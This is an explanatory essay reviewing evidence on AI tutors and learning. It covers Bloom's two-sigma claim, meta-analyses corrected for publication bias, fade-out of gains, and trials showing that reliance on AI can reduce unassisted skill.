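The most famous large effect in education came from narrow tests. In a 1984 essay, "The 2 Sigma Problem", the psychologist Benjamin Bloom claimed that one-to-one tutoring raises achievement by two standard deviations, or "sigmas", enough to take an average pupil to the 98th percentile. Developers of educational software have cited the claim ever since. In 2023 Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, called a talk about his organisation's AI tutor "The Two Sigma Solution".

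*Two-Sigma Tutoring* (Education Next, 2024), by Paul von Hippel, a policy researcher at the University of Texas, traces the claim to its origins. Bloom drew his own essay's best-known graph by hand to show what such an effect might look like. His evidence came almost entirely from the dissertations of two of his students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. They randomly assigned pupils to three weeks of tutoring or ordinary lessons in probability or cartography, topics they chose because the pupils knew nothing about them. On tests of those topics, the tutored pupils did score about two SDs higher.

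However, the tutored pupils also got feedback and another quiz if they did badly on one, which pupils in ordinary lessons did not. Burke estimated that this added about an hour of teaching a week. A third group, which had the feedback and repeat quizzes but no tutor, scored about 1.1 SD higher than the pupils in ordinary lessons. That leaves 0.9 SD for the tutoring itself, including any effect of the tutors' special training.

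Even the 0.9 SD result comes from a narrow test. A 1982 review of 65 tutoring studies found an average effect of 0.84 SD on tests the researchers had written and 0.27 SD on standardised tests. Only one of the 65 studies had an effect of two SDs, and a 2020 review of 96 randomised trials found none that large. Von Hippel concludes that an intensive, well-designed programme typically achieves about a third of an SD on a broad test. He thinks an AI tutor that did the same cheaply for large numbers of pupils would be a triumph.

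### Tutoring at scale

Large tutoring programmes have usually had effects of less than a third of a standard deviation (SD). Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024), in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, pooled 265 randomised trials of tutoring by people and found an average effect of 0.42 SD. But most of the trials were small, and effects were steadily smaller in larger programmes.

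| Pupils offered tutoring | Average effect (SD) |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 0.55 |
| 100 to 399 | 0.32 |
| 400 to 999 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 or more | 0.14 |

Among US trials that used standardised tests, the effect was 0.21 SD for programmes with 400 to 999 pupils and 0.16 SD for larger ones. The 0.16 figure is very imprecise because only nine trials of any kind had tutored 1,000 pupils or more.

Programmes that schools set up after the pandemic had even smaller effects. In eight US districts that together tutored more than 12,000 pupils, the effects were 0.03 SD in maths and 0.07 in reading, neither statistically significant. The UK's National Tutoring Programme raised younger pupils' scores by 0.06 SD in maths and 0.03 in English, but did not raise those of 14- to 16-year-olds. These studies did not assign pupils at random, so their comparisons are less reliable than those in the trials,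 but they cover programmes of the size that governments run.

Kraft and colleagues found mixed evidence that publication bias explains the decline. Part of it may arise because small programmes often pick similar pupils, whose scores have a small SD, so the same gain in scores gives a larger effect size. But much of the decline may be real. Larger programmes gave each tutor more pupils and each pupil less tutoring, and recent ones struggled with staffing and attendance. They may also have reached pupils who had less to gain. AI tutoring doesn't need staff in the same way, but pupils can still miss sessions.

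A small trial can overstate what a large programme will achieve even if its own estimate is exactly right, and correcting for publication bias does not fix this.

### Large claims for ChatGPT

The first reviews of research on ChatGPT reported effects well above those of human tutors. In May 2025 Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan pooled 51 studies and reported that ChatGPT improved students' learning performance by an effect size (Hedges' *g*) of 0.867, which would take an average student to the 81st percentile. They recommended that governments promote ChatGPT in schools and universities. Within a year the paper had 492,000 views and 270 citations, according to GovTech's *Science Journal Retracts Oft-Cited Paper on Positive Impact of ChatGPT* (2026).

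The journal, *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, retracted the paper on 22 April 2026. According to 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* (2026), the retraction notice cited "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" without specifying them and said that Wang and Fan had not responded. Critics had already identified specific problems. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT* listed numerous mistakes in copying data from the original studies. The Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi noted that some of those studies came from low-quality and possibly predatory journals, and that 33 of the 51 had fewer than 35 students in the ChatGPT group. If the comparison groups were about the same size, a study that small could hardly report a statistically significant gain below 0.47 SD, even if the true effect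 was smaller.

Other reviews with similar results are still in print. Deng and colleagues (2025) pooled 62 studies and found an effect of 0.70. Yeo and Lansford (2025), in *Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Educational Functioning*, pooled 228 studies of various kinds of AI and reported a correlation of 0.53 between using AI and cognitive outcomes. For two groups of equal size, that correlation is equivalent to about 1.25 SD, more than the average US pupil gains in reading between first and second grade.

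### Estimating what is missing

When studies go unpublished, their absence affects the pattern of published results. *Z-Curve Plot* (Bartoš and Schimmack, 2025) explains how to look for this effect. The analyst first divides each study's estimate by its standard error. The result, the z-statistic, is the number of standard errors between the estimate and zero, so a statistically significant gain has a z of at least 1.96.

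The analyst then plots how many studies have each value of z. If no studies are missing, the plot should be smooth around 1.96, because that threshold is only a convention. In the invented literature of 1,000 trials, about 39 have a z just below the threshold, between 1.76 and 1.96, and about 30 have one just above it, between 1.96 and 2.16. The journals publish only 4 of those just below and all 30 of those just above. A sharp drop just below 1.96 suggests that non-significant results are missing, and a sharp drop just below zero suggests that results where people did worse with AI are missing.

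This is better evidence than the more common funnel plot, which compares effects in small and large studies. Simpson gives innocent reasons why small studies might show larger effects, a pattern from which many reviewers infer that small studies with disappointing results are missing. Researchers who expect a small effect sensibly recruit more people, and those who can recruit only a few may choose a more sensitive test. Neither practice would produce a sharp jump in the number of results at 1.96.

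There are two main ways to correct the average. A selection model estimates how likely a non-significant result is to be published, compared with a significant one. In the invented literature, that figure is one in ten. Each of the 90 published results that were not significant gains therefore stands for ten original trials, so about 810 trials are missing. Counting each of the 90 ten times lowers the average from 0.22 to 0.10 SD. With real studies, the analyst has to estimate the publication rate, the average effect and the true variation between studies all at once, so the corrected average is much less certain.

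The other method, PET-PEESE, fits a line through the studies' effects to predict the effect in a study with a standard error of zero. PET plots the effects against their standard errors, and PEESE plots them against the squares of the standard errors. Suppose that only significant gains are published, as in the last column of the first table. Published trials with a standard error of 0.24 would then show an average gain of 0.57 SD, and those with a standard error of 0.10 would show 0.25 SD. A line through those two points gives a corrected effect of 0.02 SD with PET and 0.18 SD with PEESE. The true effect is 0.10 SD, so PET corrects too much and PEESE too little.

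*Meta-analyses in psychology often overestimate evidence for and size of effects* explains that analysts can't simply pick the bias correction method that suits their data, because knowing which method is suitable requires knowing how the bias works, and that requires having already corrected for it. František Bartoš and his co-authors therefore use robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA), which runs many models and averages their estimates, giving more weight to models that predict the observed results better. Some of the models assume no effect, or no publication bias. Six are selection models with different assumptions about which results get published, and two are versions of PET-PEESE.

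Bartoš and Schimmack tried the method on simulated studies, where they knew the truth. With no publication bias, it estimated that 3 studies were missing from a set of 300. With bias, it estimated 868, with a plausible range of 399 to 2,002. The method is much better at detecting that studies are missing than at estimating how many.

### What is left after correction

In *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*, Bartoš and co-authors applied this approach to the studies in Wang and Fan's review before its retraction. The effects shrank greatly, and the statistical evidence for any benefit disappeared. The approach corrects only for selective publication, not for any errors in the underlying data.

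*Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, a later paper by the same group, covers a wider literature of 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses, including research on older kinds of AI. It reports strong evidence of severe publication bias. Correcting for this bias reduces the average effect to 0.196 SD, about a third of the uncorrected figure. The 95% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, runs from 0.000 to 0.323, so the average effect could be zero or, by the standards of school programmes, large.

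The credible interval is for the average effect across all studies. The prediction interval, which shows where the effect in a new study would probably fall, runs from −1.521 to 1.908 SD. Effects of those sizes would move an average student down to the 6th percentile or up to the 97th. If the effects follow a bell curve, about four in ten are harmful. For human tutoring, Kraft and colleagues report a much narrower prediction interval, from −0.31 to 1.16 SD.

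It's hard to believe that real AI tools differ that much. Much of the spread probably comes from differences in the studies' tests, standard deviations and comparison groups. Whatever the cause, the average of 0.196 tells a school almost nothing about what a particular tool will do for its pupils. The researchers looked for types of study in which AI consistently helped and found none. Studies from before and after 2023, when chatbots became common, gave much the same results.

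A few narrower reviews show less sign of missing studies. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and Reinhold, 2026), a regularly updated review of generative AI in maths, found weak evidence against publication bias. Its adjusted average effect was 0.50 SD, but the interval ran from 0.00 to 0.72. In programming, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found only a small effect on learning, between 0.06 and 0.21 SD depending on which study the analysts left out. Egger's test, which checks a funnel plot for lopsidedness, showed no sign of bias. That is only mildly reassuring, because Bartoš and Schimmack warn that the test often misses bias.

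### Comparisons that cannot isolate the AI

Finding the missing studies would not help much if the published ones did not measure what AI adds. In *ChatGPT in education. An effect in search of a cause*, Weidlich, Gašević and Drachsler (2025) set out three things a reader needs to know about any such experiment: exactly what the students did with ChatGPT, what the comparison group did instead, and whether the outcome was a valid measure of learning. Only a small minority of the experiments they sampled from the review by Deng and colleagues met all three conditions.

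Some studies used ChatGPT to correct grammar, while others used it as a tutor that asked questions and responded to the answers, so an average across them doesn't measure the effect of either use. Students who keep ChatGPT during the final test may also score higher because they have help, as in an open-book exam, without having become more skilled on their own.

Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026), in *Color Me Confounded*, checked whether the ChatGPT and comparison groups in the studies behind Deng's review and Wang and Fan's had the same teaching methods, amount of time and practice for the test. Often they did not, or the study reported too little to tell. If the ChatGPT group also had more practice, just as Bloom's tutored pupils had more quizzes, nobody can say how much of the gain came from ChatGPT.

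Weidlich and colleagues think the pooled effects could be too low as well as too high, since a badly designed use of ChatGPT might hide what a better one could do. What a result means also depends on what AI was compared with. *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?* (Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues, 2025) found a difference of 0.25 SD in favour of AI feedback over feedback from people, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.60. That is a null result, but feedback about as good as a teacher's might still be very welcome in a school with too few teachers to comment on every essay.

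### What a corrected average can and cannot show

Code Acts in Education's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education* describes Patrick O'Neill's audit of a sample of meta-analyses in the field. He found that none provided a valid basis for its claims, partly because each pooled studies that measured different things. Statistical correction makes the average of such studies less misleading, but it can't make the studies comparable, so the average still doesn't describe the effect of anything in particular.

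Even if the corrected average were near zero, some AI tools could still work. If half of them raised scores by 0.3 SD and the other half lowered them by 0.3 SD, the average would be zero, but the choice of tool would matter a great deal. Bartoš and co-authors think it plausible that AI helps students learn, but they argue that the published studies are too weak to show whether it does. They call for careful experiments with analyses registered in advance.

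Such experiments were scarce even for the older tutoring software that schools had used for decades. *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (2025), a review of that software in US schools, began with 2,218 studies, of which only 18 met its standards.

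## Whether gains last once the help ends

A careful experiment can still mislead if it ends too soon. The Nigerian pupils took their test at the end of the six-week programme, so the test could not show what they would know a year later. When a measured gain shrinks after the treatment ends, researchers call it **fade-out**. They know about it mostly from school and nursery programmes that did not involve AI.

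### How fast gains shrink

The broadest evidence comes from *Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts on Social-Emotional and Cognitive Skills* (Hart, Bailey and colleagues, 2024), which collected 86 randomised trials of programmes for children and teenagers, with 56,662 participants. The trials measured 450 outcomes both at the end of the programme and at least once afterwards. Some outcomes were cognitive, such as school achievement, and others were social or emotional.

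The researchers used the effect at the end of each programme to predict the effect at follow-up. Gains in both cognitive skills and social and emotional skills faded. Six to twelve months after the programme, an initial effect of a given size predicted about the same later effect for both kinds of skill. After one to two years, less of the initial effect remained, and cognitive gains had, if anything, lasted slightly better.

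Programmes also had a small later effect that the first test did not predict, so small initial gains shrank proportionally less than large ones. As a made-up example, suppose the effect after a year is 0.02 SD plus 40% of the first effect. A programme that starts with a gain of 0.10 SD would keep 0.06 SD, or 60%, while one that starts with 0.50 SD would keep 0.22 SD, or 44%.

Chance may explain part of this pattern. Some of the trials with the largest first effects probably owe part of them to luck on the day of the test, and such luck seldom repeats a year later. The gain would then seem to fade even if no pupil had forgotten anything. A very large first result from a small trial is likely to shrink, both because luck probably inflated it and because real gains tend to fade.

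A large initial effect is still a good sign for later effects. In *Predicting Persistence and Fadeout Across Multi-Site RCTs*, Watts, Botvin and colleagues (2026) studied an early maths curriculum tested at many sites. The sites with the largest effects at the end of the programme tended to have the largest effects a year later. Knowing how closely teachers had followed the curriculum, or how much of it the children had received, added little to the prediction beyond the initial effect. Watts and colleagues conclude that evaluators can use immediate results to forecast later ones.

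### Why gains fade

A gain can disappear because people forget what they learned, but also because the comparison group catches up. Suppose that tutored pupils score 60 at the end of a programme and comparison pupils score 50. A year later the tutored pupils score 70 and the comparison pupils 68. Both groups have improved, but the gain has fallen from 10 points to 2.

Many researchers in early education prefer to call this "catch-up". They see it as a fair outcome, since children who missed the programme eventually learn the same things. Bailey, Watts and Hart (2026) consider the term misleading, because a comparison group is meant to show how the tutored pupils would have done without tutoring. If comparison pupils reach 68, the tutored pupils would have reached about 68 anyway, so a year later the tutoring has added only 2 points.

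Catch-up is especially likely for skills that nearly everyone eventually masters. A nursery programme can teach children the alphabet early, but their lead ends once their classmates learn it too. The head start may still be useful. For example, an employer benefits when a recruit becomes competent six months early, even if the other recruits catch up later.

The tests can also exaggerate fade-out. If the first test closely matches the lessons and the second covers a whole year's work, the effect will be smaller on the second test even if pupils have kept everything they learned. The effect also shrinks, when measured in SDs, if the spread of scores grows. A lead of 3 words a minute is 0.5 SD when the SD is 6 words but 0.25 SD when the SD has grown to 12, though the children are still just as far ahead. These problems can make fade-out look faster than it is, but they do not explain all of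 it.

Watts and colleagues found that effects faded faster at sites where pupils learned more in the following year. This fits catch-up, because good ordinary teaching soon brings the comparison children level. It fits less well with a popular theory that gains fade because next year's teacher goes back over material the programme's pupils already know, so they can't build on their lead. If that theory were right, gains should last longest where pupils go on to learn a lot.

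If secondary schools follow the same pattern, slow progress in Nigerian classrooms might help the chatbot group keep its lead. Pupils who learn little English in an ordinary year would take longer to catch up. But the chatbot group could still forget what it had learned.

### Adult benefits after test gains have faded

Some childhood programmes have measurable effects on adults long after most of the gain in test scores has gone. *Childhood Interventions and Life Course Development*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials with long follow-ups, estimates these adult effects at about 0.04 SD, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.09. An effect of that size would move a person from the 50th percentile to just below the 52nd.

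This is good evidence against dismissing a programme because its test gains have faded. But the adult effects were about as large as the effects on children's skills that remained after fade-out, so they don't show that the original gain was hidden and later came back in full.

Programmes with larger first effects on children's skills tended to have larger effects in adulthood, but the link was not very strong. Nobody knows quite how the adult benefits arise, though the programmes may have changed habits or opportunities that the tests did not measure. The meta-analysis concludes that theories need revision if they assume adult benefits depend on children keeping the skills they were taught. For an AI tutor, neither high test scores at the end of term nor the fading of that advantage a year later reliably predicts what pupils will gain as adults.

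### What an assumption about persistence does to a headline

Without follow-up data, researchers must assume how long a gain will last, and that assumption can matter more than the test result. De Simone and colleagues studied a programme in Nigeria but did not measure how long the gain in English lasted, leaving that to future studies. Assuming that the gain lasts three years instead of one raises it from 0.3 to 0.9 learning-adjusted years of schooling. The paper's introduction gives the higher figure, "up to 0.9 year of high-performance education".

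Their estimate of the economic benefit assumes that the gain lasts much longer. They project that better English will raise pupils' wages by 14%, or $392 to $630 a year. The pupils were about 15, and the projection assumes they start work at 20 and earn the extra money for 40 years. In today's money, that is $7,767 to $12,517 per pupil, from a programme that cost about $48 per pupil.

The table keeps the test result, the wage figures and the 3% discount rate, and changes only what happens to the gain.

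| What happens to the gain in English | Learning-adjusted years over three years | Extra lifetime wages per pupil, in today's money | Return on each $1 spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| It lasts in full | 0.9 | $7,767 to $12,517 | $161 to $260 |
| It falls to 0.04 SD after a year and stays there | 0.4 | About $1,300 to $2,100 | $27 to $44 |
| It halves every year | 0.5 | About $21 to $33 | $0.43 to $0.69 |
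| It disappears after one year | 0.3 | Nothing | Nothing |

The first row gives the researchers' own figures. The second uses the effect on adults found for the childhood programmes, which may be a poor guide to a chatbot for teenagers. With that effect, the programme would still repay its cost many times over. If the gain halved every year, little would be left by the time the pupils started work, and the programme would lose money. A second test one year later would cost little compared with a national roll-out and would show which row is nearest the truth.

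### Taking the chatbot away from pupils

Even on the first day, a test without AI can show that people who did well with a chatbot learned less than they would have without it. To detect this, researchers have to measure the same people's performance with AI and their skill without it.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, did this in maths lessons at a large secondary school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions. A teacher first went over a topic the class had already covered. The pupils then worked on practice problems, and finally sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. Both the practice and the exam counted towards the pupils' grades.

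The classes differed only in the practice period. Some had just their books and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4 and worked much like ChatGPT. A third set had GPT Tutor, which was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. Teachers had supplied it with the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes.

| Help during practice | Average practice score | Average exam score, no help |
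|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Books, notes and GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Books, notes and GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. Exam scores were low to begin with, so the 17% drop was only 5.4 points out of 100, or 0.19 SD (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.35 SD). GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, but its effect on the exam was close to zero, with an interval from a loss of 0.11 SD to a gain of 0.08 SD. The tutor version therefore largely removed the harm but did not make pupils noticeably better at maths than books and notes did.

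Bastani and colleagues think the plain chatbot, GPT Base, did harm mainly because pupils used it as a "crutch", getting answers from it without working through the problems themselves. They drew this conclusion because the chatbot's errors of reasoning in practice made little difference to how pupils did on the matching exam problems. The chatbot was often wrong. When the researchers gave it the practice problems with the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?", it was right only 51% of the time. Pupils who used it also did much worse in practice on the problems it tended to get wrong.

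If they are right, a more accurate chatbot would not solve the problem. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths than GPT-4 did in 2023, which makes it even easier to hand in good work without learning anything.

Pupils who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and those who used GPT Tutor believed they had done significantly better. A survey of users would therefore have missed both the harm from GPT Base and the lack of benefit from GPT Tutor.

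The trial measured how much pupils learned from a practice period by giving them an exam straight afterwards. It did not find that they became 17% worse at maths in general or lost skills they already had. The paper's 2025 journal version had a narrower title, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar test with adults. They recruited 52 people who wrote Python code every week but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio, using instructions and web search. Half also had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. All participants then took a quiz without AI on how Trio works, what a piece of code does and what is wrong with it.

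The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. The paper reports this as 17%, though 4.15 out of 27 is about 15 percentage points. The effect size was 0.74 SD, enough to move an average participant down to about the 23rd percentile. With only 26 people in each group, the interval is wide, from roughly 0.2 to 1.3 SD. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, although everyone in it finished the second task in time and four people in the other group did not.

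The study's 20-person pilot is a good example of how small trials exaggerate effects. The loss in the pilot was 1.7 SD. Shen and Tamkin expected a smaller loss in the main study and planned for half as much, 0.85 SD. Some of the difference between the pilot and main results may have come from the hints on basic Python that they added after the pilot.

Earlier pilots had failed because people in the comparison group used AI despite explicit warnings, about 35% in the first pilot and 25% in the second. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings. An online study without such checks could easily end up comparing two groups of AI users.

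The recordings also suggest that people learned more without AI because they ran into more errors, typically three compared with one in the AI group, and had to fix them. Several of these errors came from misunderstanding Trio. The groups differed most on questions about finding faults in code.

The average doesn't show the large differences between people in the AI group. Shen and Tamkin sorted most of these people by how they had used the assistant.

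| How people used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then let it take over | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

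The table is weak evidence about how people should use AI, because the participants chose how to use the assistant. Asking questions may well help people learn, but those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more capable to start with. The best result also comes from only two people. To find out whether a way of using AI protects learning, researchers would have to assign people to it at random, much as Bastani and colleagues assigned classes to two versions of a chatbot.

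The writer Tom Smykowski, cited in InfoQ (2026), points out that the study concerns learning something new, not AI's effect on programmers in general. Shen and Tamkin also paid participants a flat fee and told them to work as fast as they could, which gave them less reason to learn Trio than someone who needed it for a job would have had.

Losses can fade as well as gains. Both trials tested people straight after they had used AI, when the comparison group's extra knowledge was fresh. A month later that group may have forgotten much of it, or the AI group may have caught up in later lessons or at work. The gap could also grow if people who rely on AI once start to rely on it every day. Shen and Tamkin acknowledge that skills form over months or years and call for studies that follow people for longer.

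### Doctors who already had the skill

A different question for experienced workers is whether they lose skills they already have. During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

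Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021 and used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

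This observational study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed over the winter could have contributed to the decline. In January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

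One of their results suggests that the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. With the AI switched on, the detection rate was 25.3%, below the 28.4% the doctors had achieved before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues offer another explanation, that working with AI had made the doctors less attentive when it was off. In that case, trials that compare AI with unassisted doctors at the same clinic may overstate its benefit, because the comparison doctors are already performing below their usual standard.

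The consequences for patients are also uncertain. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp (any growth, whether or not it is an adenoma) of 5 millimetres or more.

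| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers allowed for differences between patients, those doctors were no better or worse after losing it than before they had it. The experienced doctors showed no significant change at any stage.

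These null results don't rule out a moderate loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the last phase and the first was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. With a starting rate of 28.3%, that interval implies a final rate between about 23% and 31%. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Nearly a year and a half passed on average between their first and last phases, so ordinary improvement with practice could have hidden some loss.

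The two studies could both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors get used to working without AI again. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats the Polish result as a reason for more research and concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such harms are.

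### When unassisted skill matters

A tool that is always available can be useful without teaching its users a skill. Few people would object to a translation app because its users still can't speak the language, if all they wanted was to read a menu. Shen and Tamkin cite two earlier studies in which AI improved people's writing or data analysis, but the improvement did not carry over to work they did without it. One of the studies likens AI to an "exoskeleton", and help that lasts only while the tool is in use may be all that an employer needs.

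Unassisted skill matters more if people have to check what the AI produces. Anthropic, which supported the Trio study and sells coding assistants, argues that people will still need the skill to catch errors and oversee AI where mistakes are serious. If so, the Trio results are a concern, because the AI group did worst on finding faults in code. Aviation has had a similar problem, and according to Bastani and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration advised pilots to use autopilot less so that they could still fly safely when it failed.

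Beginners have more to lose than experts from relying on AI, because they need basic skills to learn harder ones. A pupil who relies on a chatbot for fractions will have trouble with algebra, even if no employer ever asks for either without a computer. So the same tool could suit a senior programmer who already knows a library but hold back a junior one who doesn't.

AI is often available only some of the time, so performance with it and performance without it both matter. A pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, cited by Budzyń and colleagues, found that AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose that a doctor's detection rate is 8.1 points above its original level with AI and 6 points below it without AI. A clinic's overall detection rate would then rise if it used AI in more than 43% of examinations. But if the doctors working without AI in those trials were already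 6 points below their original rate, AI raises that original rate by only 2.1 points, and the clinic would have to use it in more than 74% of examinations.

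## Questions to put to a claim, and how far to discount it

Most of what education research has learned about exaggerated results fits into seven questions. They apply equally to findings that AI does not help.

1. What was the raw result, before anyone converted it? A conversion can make a small change sound large. A treatment that halves the rate of a cancer may only lower it from 2 cases in 1,000 people to 1, and Lortie-Forgues and colleagues cite evidence that doctors and patients judge a treatment differently depending on which version they read.
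2. What did the comparison group have, and did both groups spend the same time? Extra lessons can raise scores with or without a chatbot. But if comparison pupils use a chatbot at home, or pick things up from friends in the AI group, the measured gain will be too small.
3. Who wrote the test? Researchers' own tests usually show larger gains than general exams. If people use AI during the test, it may also earn them marks for fluent or lengthy answers without improving the skill in question, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns.
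4. How large was the study, and how many other results might have gone unreported? Small studies produce more flukes, and journals tend to publish the impressive ones.
5. Who declined to take part, and who dropped out? Volunteers may differ from other people, so the result may not apply to those who would have refused. Dropouts can bias the result itself if one group loses more of its weaker members than the other.
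6. Did the researchers measure the gain later, or without the AI? Gains often fade, and people who do well with a chatbot may do no better without it, or even worse.
7. Which model did people use, and when? A result from 2023 may be a poor guide to current models. Companies also update their products, so people at the start and end of a trial may not have used the same one.

Researchers interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* pointed out that a trial's results depend on how good the participants are at using AI, as well as on the model. Some people may not realise, for example, that they can upload a photograph of a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. Access to several models may also help, because people can ask one to check another's work. *Principles and Guidelines* therefore recommends treating a single study as evidence about one combination of people, task, setting and AI, not about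 AI in general.

One bad answer may be enough to discredit a claim, so readers can't add up the seven answers to get a score. For example, if the AI group had twice as much teaching as the comparison group, recruiting 10,000 more pupils would only give a more precise measure of the combined effect of the chatbot and the extra teaching. Chance is easier to deal with, because readers can use a simple formula to work out how far to discount a noisy result.

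### Shrinking a noisy result

Noisy estimates tend to be too large. *The shrinkage trilogy* (2020) explains this by describing three statistics papers, one of which used more than 20,000 medical trials to measure the exaggeration. The remedy, which statisticians call shrinkage, is to pull an estimate towards what similar studies usually find.

How far to pull it depends on the prior, a description of the effects a reader should expect before seeing the new result. The prior's mean is the average effect of similar programmes. Its SD measures how much the true effect differs from one programme to another, which is separate from how much pupils' scores differ. Squaring the prior's SD gives the prior variance, and the formula is then:

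weight = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + squared standard error)

estimate = weight × result + (1 − weight) × prior mean

The weight falls from nearly 1 for a precise study, whose result barely changes, to nearly 0 for a very noisy one, where the estimate is almost entirely the prior.

For example, a prior could have a mean of 0.10 SD, the typical effect in trials of school programmes, and a standard deviation of 0.15 SD. If true effects follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of programmes would then have effects between −0.05 and 0.25 SD, and one in forty would have an effect above 0.39 SD.

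Now suppose a trial of an AI tutor, with 32 people in each of two groups, measures a gain of 0.80 SD with a standard error of 0.25. The prior variance is 0.15², or 0.0225, and the squared standard error is 0.0625. The weight on the trial's result is 0.0225 ÷ (0.0225 + 0.0625) = 0.265, so the estimate is 0.265 × 0.80 + 0.735 × 0.10 = 0.29 SD. The table compares this with the gain in English in the Nigerian chatbot trial.

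| | Invented 64-person trial | Nigerian trial, English |
|---|---|---|
| Reported effect (SD) | 0.80 | 0.238 |
| Standard error (SD) | 0.25 | 0.068 |
| Weight on the result | 0.265 | 0.83 |
| Weight on the prior | 0.735 | 0.17 |
| Estimate after shrinkage (SD) | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 95% range after shrinkage (SD) | 0.03 to 0.54 | 0.09 to 0.34 |

The small trial's reported effect would move an average pupil to the 79th percentile, but the shrunken estimate would move them only to the 61st. The prior carries as much information as a trial of about 178 people, so it gets almost three times as much weight as the actual trial, which had 64.

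The main doubts about the Nigerian result concern the comparison and the test, and the formula can't correct for them. The trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the 18 hours of extra sessions that came with it. The test closely matched those sessions, although De Simone and colleagues also found a gain of 0.21 SD on the school's own, broader English exam. Of the pupils offered the programme, 64% took the trial's test, against 50% of the others. Noise and arithmetic are lesser doubts, because the formula hardly changes the result and reviewers at the World Bank reproduced every table and figure in the paper in December 2025.

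The same method works for a ratio, such as a risk ratio, if the analyst first takes its logarithm. Doubling and halving then count as equal and opposite changes.

### Choosing the prior

In *The BASIE (BAyeSian Interpretation of Estimates) Framework for Interpreting Findings*, Deke, Finucane and Thal (2022) advise education researchers to select earlier evidence for the prior and then check how sensitive their conclusions are to that choice. The next table shows this check for the two trials. The SDs in all but the last row are illustrative.

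| Where the prior mean comes from | Prior mean | Prior SD | 64-person trial (0.80) becomes | Nigerian English result (0.238) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large trials in England and the US, published whatever they found | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Typical school programmes | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| The same, but allowing more variation | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Generative AI in maths | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
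| AI in education, corrected for publication bias | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.24 |

The estimate for the small trial ranges from 0.16 to 0.75 SD depending on the prior, so any single figure someone quotes for it mostly reflects their prior. The Nigerian estimate stays between 0.18 and 0.29 SD. In the first row, the small trial's estimate is lower than the Nigerian one, although the small trial reported a gain more than three times as large.

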